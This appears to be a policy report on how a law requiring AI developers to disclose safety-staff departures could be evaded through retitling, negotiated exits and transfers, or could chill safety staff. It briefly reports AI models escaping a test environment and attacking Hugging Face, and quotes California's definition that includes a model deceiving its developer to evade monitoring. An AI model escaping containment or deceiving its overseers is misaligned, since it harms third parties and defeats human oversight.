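# How AI developers could avoid a duty to disclose safety staff departures, and whom the duty could silence

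## What an exit-disclosure duty is and where it can fail

An exit-disclosure duty is a legal duty on a company to report the departure of certain staff to a regulator or the public. Such duties have existed in some professions for decades. In the United States, a listed company must announce a change of auditor, and a hospital must report a doctor who gives up the right to practise there while under investigation. No government appears to have required AI companies to report the departure of safety staff, so most of the evidence on how these companies and their employees would react comes from those professions.

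A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI. Lawmakers tend to define the category by computing power. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, covers a company once it starts training a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Most of the law's obligations apply only if the company takes in more than $500 million a year, according to a survey of AI laws by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

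A developer's safety staff check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, look for ways it might escape its makers' control, and write up the results for the managers deciding on a release. People disagree about who counts as safety staff, and the definition affects which departures a developer would have to disclose.

### Why a departure is informative

Most of what outsiders know about safety inside these companies comes from the companies themselves, and SB 53 is designed to work this way. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes a bargain in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to check it (Ziosi, 2026). Government checking is still new. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups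 told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. These groups are campaigners, and "any" is too strong now that developers must publish frameworks and report incidents. But those documents still mostly give the company's version.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks. They imagine a company that finds in a routine internal test that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks once a user gets past its restrictions. A rival has just released a strong model, so the company adds safeguards that its own employees think anyone could get around, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. Nothing in the published report would look odd, but if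 the person who ran the test resigned that month, a regulator who heard about the resignation would have a reason to ask questions.

Resigning can also be expensive, which makes it harder to dismiss as grumbling. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to Bullock and Arnold, the company had been pressing departing employees to accept very broad terms of this sort or lose their equity, and it quickly apologised and promised not to enforce them. The episode bears indirectly on the case for a duty, because if contracts can buy silence, outsiders cannot tell whether a leaver (the person whose employment or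 role is ending) who says nothing is content or contractually bound.

Even so, a departure doesn't reliably indicate a safety problem. People leave jobs for more money, for a shorter commute, or because they dislike their manager. Even a departure that follows a safety dispute can be hard to interpret. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. A regulator notified of her departure would have known where to look but very little about what it would find.

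Whistleblower law deals with part of this problem by protecting employees who report dangers or violations, but it relies on an employee to come forward. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would bar companies from retaliating but place no affirmative obligations on them, which Bullock and Arnold consider a virtue. An exit-disclosure duty would require the company itself to report departures. Its advantage is that a filing would not depend on one person's courage, but the company would rather not make that filing.

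### The simple rule and its parts

A single hypothetical sentence is enough to expose most of the difficulties:

> "Within ten business days, a large developer must file a notice when a member of its safety team resigns because of a disagreement about safety, stating the reason."

This report calls this the simple rule. It is clear and easy to defend publicly. Its trigger, the set of conditions that oblige the company to file a notice, has three parts: the person, the event and the motive. The rule also sets a deadline and specifies what the notice must contain. A company could try to get around the duty through any of these elements.

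| Part | Words in the simple rule | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "a member of its safety team" | Whether someone who tests models inside a product group belongs to the team, and who decides |
| What event | "resigns" | Dismissals, negotiated exits, transfers to other work |
| Why | "because of a disagreement about safety" | Mixed motives, and whose account of the motive counts |
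| When | "Within ten business days" | Whether the clock starts at the resignation letter, the last day of work or the last day on the payroll |
| What is said | "stating the reason" | How much detail is enough, and whether the leaver may see or answer it |

The "who" part defines the covered role, which is the job whose holder's departure can trigger the duty. The "why" part is a reason condition, which limits filings to people who left for a stated kind of reason. The rule also doesn't specify who receives the notice. For a leaver looking for another job, a confidential filing with a regulator is very different from a public announcement.

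A filing is due only if the conditions on person, event and motive all hold, so a company that wants to stay quiet needs only to avoid meeting one of them. The duty would also miss some departures that no company tried to hide. For illustration, if four in five of the departures a regulator would want to know about met each condition, independently of the others, only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) would produce a notice. OpenAI's dismissal of its safety executive would not have required a notice, whatever the true motive, because she did not resign.

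Tightening one phrase helps less than it seems to, because companies can then exploit another part of the rule, which is called displacement. For example, if a legislature replaced "resigns" with "leaves for any cause", a company could no longer avoid disclosure by turning a resignation into an agreed exit, but it could still do so by arguing that the employee was not on the safety team.

### Avoidance and chilling

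A rule like this can fail in two ways. The first is avoidance, where the company arranges roles, departures or wording so that no filing is due or the filing reveals little. The second is a chilling effect, where individuals hold back from lawful speech or action because they fear the consequences. Safety staff might stop objecting, or resign with a bland letter to keep their names out of a regulator's files. Applicants might prefer employers the rule doesn't cover. Managers might grow wary of hiring a blunt candidate whose resignation they might later have to explain.

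A single act can both avoid the duty and chill staff from speaking up. Suppose Ines, who tests models at a large developer, believes the checks on its next release were too short and plans to set out her objections in a memo. After a briefing on the new exit-disclosure law, her manager asks the whole team to raise such worries in conversation from now on, because anything on paper could end up in a filing. Ines talks to the manager, gets nowhere and resigns a month later with a polite two-line letter. The company's lawyers search the files for evidence that she left over safety, find none and conclude that no notice is due, so the company avoids the duty. The same instruction also chills two of her colleagues who had the same doubts. They decide not to raise them at all, since they would have no record to point to if the conversation went badly, and the manager may never learn of their decision.

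Avoidance and chilling effects are worth considering separately because they leave different evidence. Avoidance tends to show up in job titles, settlement agreements and leaving dates, which a patient investigator can count. A chilling effect is harder to detect because it stops people from writing things down, such as a memo they would otherwise have written. A lack of hard evidence is therefore weaker reassurance about chilling than about avoidance.

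The remedies can also conflict. One response to the manager's instruction would be to make companies log every safety objection and ask every departing employee why they are leaving. Lawyers would then find it harder to conclude that Ines left for no particular reason, but her two colleagues, who are already nervous, would have a permanent log to worry about.

### The law in December 2026

No enacted AI law, and no major bill before Congress, appears to contain a duty to report the departure of safety staff. METR's survey, updated in July 2026, covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's rules for the most capable models. It lists no such duty, though METR warns that its summary does not replace the statutes. The three main federal bills are the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares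 them without mentioning such a duty. The sponsors' own description of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't mention one either. FRONTIER has changed since July, SAFE is a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR only on December 3, so a clause on departures could still appear in any of them.

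The laws instead mostly require documents about models and procedures. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them if they don't follow it. They must also issue a report with each new model, send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, with special provisions for employees responsible for assessing or managing risk. RAISE takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties, but requires a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours. SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. In the EU, where enforcement began in August 2026, developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those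 that have signed the accompanying Code of Practice also send regulators a safety report before putting a model on the market. All three federal bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release, FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations without binding federal safety standards, and SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies.

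The simple rule would fit among these provisions. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its safety framework. The EU's Code requires its signatories to give the people responsible for risk adequate staff, money and computing power. If half of a company's safety team left, the company might well fall short of that commitment, but according to METR's account of the Code, it would have no specific duty to tell the regulator about the departures.

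### Why the evidence comes from other professions

No law requires AI developers to disclose safety staff departures, so nobody can observe how they would respond to such a duty. Their past behaviour is a poor substitute. AI companies have reorganised teams and dismissed people, but they cannot have done so to avoid a duty that did not exist, and it would be unfair to treat those decisions as practice for avoiding one.

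Auditors, company directors, doctors and brokers are more useful comparisons because organisations already have to report some of their departures. As with AI developers, the organisation knows why someone left and outsiders do not. The law requires the organisation to tell them, but leaves it a fair amount of control over the job title, the leaving date and the wording. Banks and AI laboratories probably have similar motives for using that control, so the evidence on avoidance should apply reasonably well to AI. The evidence on chilling is harder to apply because chilling depends on what the individual stands to lose.

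The first difficulty with the comparison is that AI safety staff hold no licence. Doctors and brokers appear on a register, so it is clear who is covered before any dispute begins. Directors need no licence, but company law defines who is one. The nearest equivalent for safety staff is an organisation chart, which the employer draws up. The lack of a licence also affects the person leaving. A hospital's report can threaten a doctor's right to practise anywhere, but a safety researcher has no licence to lose, which might make the chilling effect milder than in medicine. On the other hand, there are few frontier developers, and a researcher known for causing filings could quickly run out of employers. Which of these matters more is still a guess.

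There is also no settled standard of what a safe developer does. An auditor who disagrees with a client can usually cite an accounting rule that a third party can look up. AI law has so far left much of the standard to the companies. SB 53 holds a developer to the framework it wrote for itself. As METR reads the law, the Illinois audits will check whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The July FRONTIER text does define acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but two competent people could apply that test to the same model and disagree. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards, which would narrow the gap if it became law. Until a law like it passes, "a disagreement about safety" could mean a dispute over the length of one test or a conviction that the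 company should not be building the model at all, and a regulator who received the notice would have no agreed rule for judging who was right.

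## Who counts as safety staff, and how retitling escapes the definition

The simple rule covers "a member of its safety team". This wording assumes that a developer has a single safety team and that everyone can tell who is on it. OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026 put both assumptions in doubt. In February the company dissolved a team with "alignment" in its name (alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. In July it merged its safety and research teams under one vice-president. In August it publicly disagreed with the *Financial Times* about whether another of its safety teams still existed.

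These changes are useful examples because they were ordinary. No exit-disclosure duty was in force, so they were not made to avoid one. Teams and titles at a fast-growing company change several times a year, and a definition of the covered role has to keep working through those changes even when nobody is trying to get around it.

### Five ways to define a covered role

The easiest definition to check covers anyone whose job title or team name contains a word such as "safety", "alignment" or "preparedness". A regulator could do much of the checking on LinkedIn, but a company could avoid the definition just as easily by renaming the team "model quality". The definition would also cover the wrong people, such as the "trust and safety" staff who deal with abusive content at technology companies and the workplace safety staff who protect electricians at data centres. Read literally, the law would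 require a notice when any of them left.

Under a duties test, people count as safety staff if they do safety work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or designing safeguards, whatever their title. To avoid the test, a company has to change the work people do, which is harder than changing titles but possible. For example, if the law counts only people who spend at least half their time on safety, a company could divide the work of eight full-time staff among twenty people who each spend 40% of their time on it, and none of them would count.

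Dropping the time threshold would make the definition too broad. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company introduced automated monitoring of its training runs. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system alerts safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. A research engineer who takes a turn answering these alerts is managing risk for a few hours a month, but a regulator would probably learn nothing from her departure for a start-up.

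Under the third approach, the developer gives the regulator a list of names, and the departure of anyone on it requires a notice. Britain's rules for senior bank managers also work from named individuals. A list settles whether a particular person counts before any dispute, and it produces few pointless notices. But the company writes the list, so it could name four executives and leave out the thirty people who run the tests, or remove someone in March who is likely to resign in June.

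The law could instead cover everyone with access to unreleased models or to the results of risk tests. Companies need electronic permissions to control that access, so a regulator would have records to inspect. A company could avoid this definition by withdrawing permissions, which would be particularly harmful because fewer employees would see a bad test result and be able to object. The definition could also cover far too many people. If using an unreleased model to write code counts as access, most engineers at some companies would qualify. Limiting the definition to people with access to unpublished risk information would cover fewer people and be closer to the purpose of the duty.

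Finally, the law could cover all technical staff. Retitling would do little to escape this definition, although a company could still argue that someone who writes policy or reports is not technical. The main drawback is the number of notices. If a developer has 2,000 technical staff, 60 of whom work on safety, and 15% of each group leave every year, the regulator would receive 300 notices a year, of which only nine would concern safety staff.

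### How the definitions handle real cases

Achiam's case is the clearest example of a title changing before a departure. OpenAI set up his mission alignment team in 2024, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams. The team may have done less safety work than its name suggested. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, OpenAI formed it to help explain the company's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, though it also checked that internal operations matched that mission. A title test would have covered Achiam while he led this team but stopped covering him when he became chief futurist.

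It is unclear whether Achiam's second job would make him safety staff under a duties test. 秦 (2026), in the Chinese news report *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, describes the job as mainly assessing the potential risks and benefits of AI's rise. That is work on risk, but studying how AI might change society is very different from checking whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon. Achiam announced in July that he would leave on the 24th, after nine years at the company, and said he had no particular reason for going.

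Any sensible definition of safety staff would include Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who left that same month. The people who stayed are harder to classify. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety, and that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. After that merger, "its safety team" could mean the people under Jain or everyone under Glaese, including researchers who have never run a safety test. A company that wanted to report fewer departures would choose the first reading and would have a respectable argument for it.

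The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Neither side disputed that senior staff within existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Whether the team was disbanded may depend on whether a team must have its own manager or can be a set of people doing related work under one head of safety.

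Under the simple rule, whether a biological-risk specialist's departure required a notice would depend on that argument. OpenAI's denial would make the notice harder to avoid, because a company that insists its safety team still exists can't easily claim that the specialist no longer belongs to it. A company with a real duty to disclose might choose its public statements more carefully.

Two other departing employees worked at the edges of safety or outside it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and posted a letter about the dangers of AI that drew more than 100 million views within days. He had spent three years on pre-training research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Pre-training is the first main stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a huge body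 of text. It is central to making models more capable, and few people would call working on it a safety job.

Digital Market Reports (2026) reported in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. Someone in that position would know which findings went into a report and which the company left out, but might never run a test or write any code.

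The table applies the five definitions to each case as of the day of departure. The Preparedness row describes a hypothetical specialist who moved to another group and later resigned. Some answers are judgements, because public accounts rarely describe a person's daily work or computer permissions.

| Leaver | Title | Duties | Named list | Access to risk information | All technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
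| Achiam | No | Arguable | Only if OpenAI kept him on it | Unclear | Arguable |
| Heidecke | Yes | Yes | Yes, on any honest list | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Preparedness specialist | Depends on the new title | Yes | Only if the name stayed on it | Very likely | Yes |
| Coxon | No | Probably not | Unlikely | Unclear | Yes |
| Robinson | Depends on the exact title | Yes, if writing reports counts | Likely, on an honest list | Almost certainly | Arguable |

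The broadest definition is not reliably the best. Covering all technical staff would include Coxon but also produce hundreds of irrelevant notices, and it might still miss Robinson, who probably knew more about the company's safety disclosures than most of its engineers. A duties test covers the Preparedness specialist and can cover Robinson if the law mentions report writing. It misses Coxon because no reasonable wording would make pre-training a safety duty.

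### The business case for reorganising

Developers have good reasons to move safety staff around. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo seen by Maxwell Zeff of WIRED that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes a statement in which Chen said integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar reason for the Preparedness changes.

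This argument has some force, because a separate safety team may not see a model until most of the important decisions have been made, while a tester who works alongside the people building it can object in the first week. OpenAI was also changing much more than its safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* describes a month in which the company also lost its chief revenue officer and a longtime operating chief as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

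In 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described earlier uses of this argument at Meta, Google and Twitter, where a company would lose interest in a team of internal critics, dissolve it in a reorganisation and announce that its work was now everyone's responsibility. Constantin argues more narrowly that, after the changes to Preparedness, no single team has a complete view.

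A regulator could not tell from an organisation chart which description fits, and an exit-disclosure duty shouldn't depend on its guess. If the law covers only a separate safety team, a company that moves its testers into other teams for good reasons will file fewer notices, and the next company considering such a change will know this. The definition should therefore treat people the same way before and after teams merge if their work hasn't changed.

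### The wording California already uses

The nearest thing to a legal definition of safety staff is in SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the text, which defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This is a duties test, and it says nothing about titles or teams. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

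- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), causing injury, death or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

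*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, shows that the wording could cover very different numbers of people. Anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk that an outsider will gain access to the model weights, so a broad reading could include a substantial share of a company's employees. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or even only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the language probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but says a court may have to decide.

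Whistleblowers need covered-employee status for protection only when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. As LawAI explains, any employee has protection when reporting a violation of the law, including SB 53.

The definition would matter much more if an exit-disclosure duty borrowed it, and different people would have a reason to argue for the broad reading. An employee whose company has punished her for speaking up wants to be covered, and she can go to court to prove that she is. An employee who leaves gains little from proving that the company should have filed a notice about her, and she may prefer that it didn't. The company would usually decide alone whether she was covered, so it would tend to use the narrow reading unless a regulator checked.

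Sharing the definition would make it harder for a company to exclude an employee from the duty when she leaves. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, so each company already has to decide who they are. If it told an employee in May that she could use the channel because she was responsible for managing risk, it would struggle to argue in June that her departure was outside the duty. But a company that wanted to file fewer notices might narrow both groups together, and staff would then lose some whistleblower protection.

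SB 53's definition excludes contractors. According to the San Francisco Public Press, earlier drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but legislators replaced that wording between September 2 and 5, 2025, days before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies worried about trade secrets and about insiders using the protections unfairly, and that the risk grew with the number of people protected.

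It is less clear who asked for which change. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the sponsor's spokesman said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics all took part in the discussions. One bill is limited evidence of what would happen with another, but companies would have at least as much reason to seek a narrow definition in an exit-disclosure law, which would require them to report on themselves. A narrow definition could remove much of the law's coverage before it passed, without any company retitling its staff.

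The exclusion is a large gap because contractors do some of the most sensitive work. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It adds that a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but a regulator could hardly rely on such a ruling to learn about a departure within ten business days.

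### Do companies change titles when the law depends on them?

The best evidence comes from American overtime law. Employers must pay most workers extra for long hours, but salaried managers who earn more than a set amount are exempt. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and N. Bugra Ozel (2023), in *Too Many Managers*, examined job advertisements from 2010 to 2018, when the federal threshold was $455 a week. The use of managerial titles in advertisements for salaried jobs increased almost fivefold around the threshold. If employers chose titles only to describe the work, managerial titles should become more common gradually as pay rises.

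Some of the titles were implausible, such as "director of first impressions" for a front-desk assistant. The economists estimated that firms avoided about 13.5% in overtime expenses for each strategically titled manager they hired. The effect was stronger where workers had weaker rights and fewer alternatives, as expected if employers were choosing titles to save money.

Part of the jump may be innocent, because an employer might raise a genuine manager's salary just enough to cross the threshold. But that would not explain calling a front-desk assistant a "director of first impressions". The study also gives reason to doubt that a duties test is enough. Overtime law already has one, under which a title alone exempts nobody and an exempt manager must mainly do management work. Employers used the titles anyway, presumably because few front-desk assistants know the regulations and even fewer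 sue.

US federal lobbying law offers evidence about definitions based on working time. Someone need not register as a lobbyist for a client if they spend less than 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. The Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in politics, found in *Waning Influence?* (2013) that nearly half of the people who had reported lobbying in 2011 but not in 2012 still worked for the same employer. Timothy LaPira, a political scientist, estimated the same year that Washington had about as many unregistered people doing this kind of work as registered lobbyists.

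These figures are weaker evidence than the overtime study. Outsiders can't see how a firm's staff divide their time, and a person can stop lobbying but stay with the same employer. Lobbyists also had reasons other than disclosure to leave the register, since the Obama administration had restricted the hiring of registered lobbyists in 2009. Still, when only the employer can measure the percentage, it is tempting to keep it just under the threshold, at 19% for the quarter.

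AI developers have less reason to retitle staff than these employers, who save money every week by retitling a receptionist. Retitling a safety researcher would spare a developer only one notice, which might never be due. Few companies would rename a team for that alone. But a company that was already reorganising could easily choose the version that required fewer notices, and this kind of avoidance seems much more likely than a sham title.

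### Closing the gap

The first repair is a duties test that lists tasks and sets no percentage. The law could list testing models for dangerous capabilities, designing or approving safeguards, advising on whether a model is safe to release, and writing the company's published account of its risks. A person would count if any of these was a regular part of their job, regardless of their title or manager. Occasional shifts answering alerts would not count. Given the overtime evidence, the regulator would also need the power to check what people actually do, for instance by comparing a few job descriptions each year with project records and the names on internal test reports.

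This would cover someone who gets a new title but keeps the same work. It would not cover someone whose work also changes shortly before they leave, as Achiam's seems to have done. A look-back period would, because it counts anyone who held a covered role within a fixed time before leaving.

Achiam's dates show how it would work, assuming that leading the mission alignment team was a covered role and being chief futurist was not. 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, dates his new title to February 11, 2026 and his last working day to July 24, 163 days later. The results below count from February 11.

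| Look-back period | Last reportable exit date | First date on which no notice is due | Is the exit on July 24, 2026 reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | February 11, 2026 | February 12, 2026 | No |
| 12 months | February 11, 2027 | February 12, 2027 | Yes, with 202 days to spare |
| 24 months | February 11, 2028 | February 12, 2028 | Yes, with 567 days to spare |

A six-month period would have lasted until August 11, 2026 and covered him by only 18 days. Even that coverage is doubtful, because Platformer reported in February that OpenAI had disbanded the team "in recent weeks". If his old role ended before January 24, a six-month period would have missed him. The law should therefore start the period on the day the company tells the regulator about the change, which would also give the company a reason to report it promptly.

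A look-back period adds few notices. Suppose the developer with 60 safety staff moves ten of them to other work each year, and 15% of those people leave the company annually. A 12-month period would add one or two notices a year to the original nine, and a 24-month period would add about three. Twelve months seems the better choice because, when a company releases models every few months, someone who left safety work 20 months ago mostly knows about models the company has since replaced.

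The third repair makes the named list harder to manipulate. It would work in four steps:

1. The developer gives the regulator, in confidence, the name and main tasks of everyone who meets the duties test.
2. When it removes a name, it files a short explanation within ten business days, giving the person's old tasks, their new ones and who has taken over the work.
3. The look-back period starts on the date of that filing.
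4. If the regulator finds someone who meets the duties test but is not on the list, the omission is a breach in itself, even if that person never leaves.

The most useful part is the question of who has taken over the work. If the same person still does it under another title, the removal is invalid. If nobody does it, the regulator learns that the work has stopped, which matters even though no one has left the company. In the Preparedness dispute, a list like this would have shown which specialists remained, what they did and whom they reported to, so the regulator would not have needed to decide whether they were still a team.

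The list would identify the people who know most about a company's dangerous capabilities, which would interest foreign intelligence services as well as recruiters, so the regulator would have to guard it carefully. It would also need frequent updating at companies that reorganise every few months. Updating it would be a modest clerical job for 60 people but a permanent nuisance for 2,000, which is another reason to keep the duties test narrow.

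Contractors need separate treatment. The law could cover anyone who performs the listed tasks, whoever pays them, so that moving a tester to an agency would not end coverage. Whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways already protect contractors, according to the Public Press. But a specialist hired for two weeks to attack one model would trigger an uninformative notice when the contract ended as planned. Limiting coverage to contractors who have done the work for at least six months, or who led an evaluation, would remove most of these notices. It would also tempt companies to write five-month contracts, so the law should count successive contracts with the same person together.

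With these repairs, the simple rule's phrase "a member of its safety team" would become something like this:

The duty could define safety staff as "any person, whether employed or contracted, who in the past 12 months has regularly tested the developer's models for dangerous capabilities, designed or approved safeguards, advised on whether a model was safe to release, or written the developer's published account of these risks".

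The list of names and the six-month limit for contractors would go in separate clauses. The new wording covers Heidecke, Robinson and the imagined Preparedness specialist. Whether it covers Achiam depends on what he did while he led mission alignment, since explaining the company's mission to the public is not on the list of tasks. It does not cover Coxon. His resignation attracted attention without a notice, but the regulator would not learn about a pre-training researcher with the same fears who left quietly. To find that person, the regulator would have to collect notices about nearly every engineer who changes jobs.

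## What counts as a departure: mutual agreements, transfers and timing

A law that defines who counts as safety staff must also define when one of them has left. The simple rule applies only when someone "resigns", which means deciding to leave and telling the employer. But a developer can also dismiss a safety researcher, pay her to leave or move her to another team, and in each case she stops doing safety work without resigning. The law must also specify which event starts the deadline of ten business days, since a job can end in stages over several months.

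### Six ways to stop doing safety work

The table covers only cases where the person clearly belongs to the safety team and a disagreement about safety is the real cause of the event, so the only question is whether the event counts as a departure.

| Event | What happens | Does the simple rule require a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | The employee decides to end the job and gives notice | Yes |
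| Dismissal | The employer decides to end the job | No |
| Mutual separation | Both sides sign an agreement ending the job, usually with a payment | Only if the agreement calls it a resignation |
| Transfer out of the role | The employee stays at the company but stops doing safety work | No |
| Paid leave | The employee stays on the payroll but does no work | Not unless a resignation comes with it |
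| Retained adviser post | The employee gives up the job but keeps a small contract to answer occasional questions | Arguable, because the company can call it a change of role |

Only one of the six clearly requires a notice. Dismissal is probably the worst omission, because a regulator has at least as much reason to question a company that dismisses someone after a safety dispute as one whose employee resigns. Adviser posts are easier to overlook. Such a post can keep a person's shares vesting and her confidentiality terms in force, and it lets the company say truthfully that she still works with it. Most of these posts are innocent, since a sensible manager would want to be able to call the person who built the test.

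The categories also overlap. An employee told to resign by Friday or be dismissed will usually resign. Public descriptions can be even vaguer. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) are about the same three people.

### Barret Zoph and Thinking Machines

The people involved sometimes disagree about what happened, as they did when Barret Zoph, co-founder and chief technology officer of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, left in January 2026. He was not safety staff, and no disclosure duty applied to him, so his case shows only how hard a departure can be to classify.

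Woo and Palazzolo report in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* that the chief executive, Mira Murati, told a company meeting on January 14 that she had fired him. The Information reported that, an hour later, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, announced that OpenAI had hired him and two of his colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz.

Murati reportedly told staff that the reason for Zoph's departure was "unethical conduct". Simo gave a different account in a memo to OpenAI's employees, which Kahn and Goldman (2026) quote from Bloomberg's reporting in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Simo wrote that Zoph told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct, and said publicly that the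 hiring had been in the works for several weeks.

Zoph told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He also said it never gave him performance or unethical conduct as a reason, and that any suggestion otherwise was false and defamatory. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* reports both his statement and the claim by the *Journal*'s sources that Murati had worried about his productivity for months.

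These accounts don't fully contradict each other, because a company can dismiss someone for its own reasons in the same week that he plans to leave. On any of them, the simple rule would probably not have required a notice even if Zoph had run a safety team. He told the chief executive on Monday that he was considering leaving, which is not resigning, and he had lost his job by Wednesday. Nobody has reported that the company fired Metz or Schoenholz, so they presumably resigned. The word "resigns" would then have covered them but not Zoph, although all three made the same move on the same day.

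The date to report is also not obvious. According to The Independent, Zoph had returned from a break in July 2025 to a technical role with fewer responsibilities, a change he called common for managers. If the law had covered his management duties, that change might have been the reportable event, six months before the firing. By August 2026, when Google hired him, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026) described his exit from Thinking Machines as a sudden departure after a disagreement with Murati, which reads most naturally as a resignation.

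To apply the simple rule to a case like this, a regulator would have to establish who said what on a Monday and whether it amounted to a decision. If the test were only whether he had stopped doing the job, all the parties would agree on the answer.

### What a company can offer for a quiet exit

Zoph's exit was public and bitter. Most employers would rather reach an agreement, and the simplest thing they can offer is severance pay. American law generally doesn't require it, so an employer can ask for something in return, usually a promise not to sue.

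Equity is often worth more. Shares vest when an employee has worked long enough to own them outright, and someone who leaves a week too early may get nothing. Coxon, the pre-training researcher, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he resigned after four months at Anthropic, where shares vest only after six. He therefore left with no Anthropic equity, although he still had some from OpenAI.

An employee who leaves before shares vest can lose a large sum. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000 in shares. If shares vested in proportion to time worked, an employee in Coxon's position on median pay would give up about $120,000 to $160,000 by leaving before the six-month vesting date rather than on it. A company could offer such an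 employee two months of paid leave, so that the shares vest, in exchange for signing an agreement. Axios reports no such offer to Coxon.

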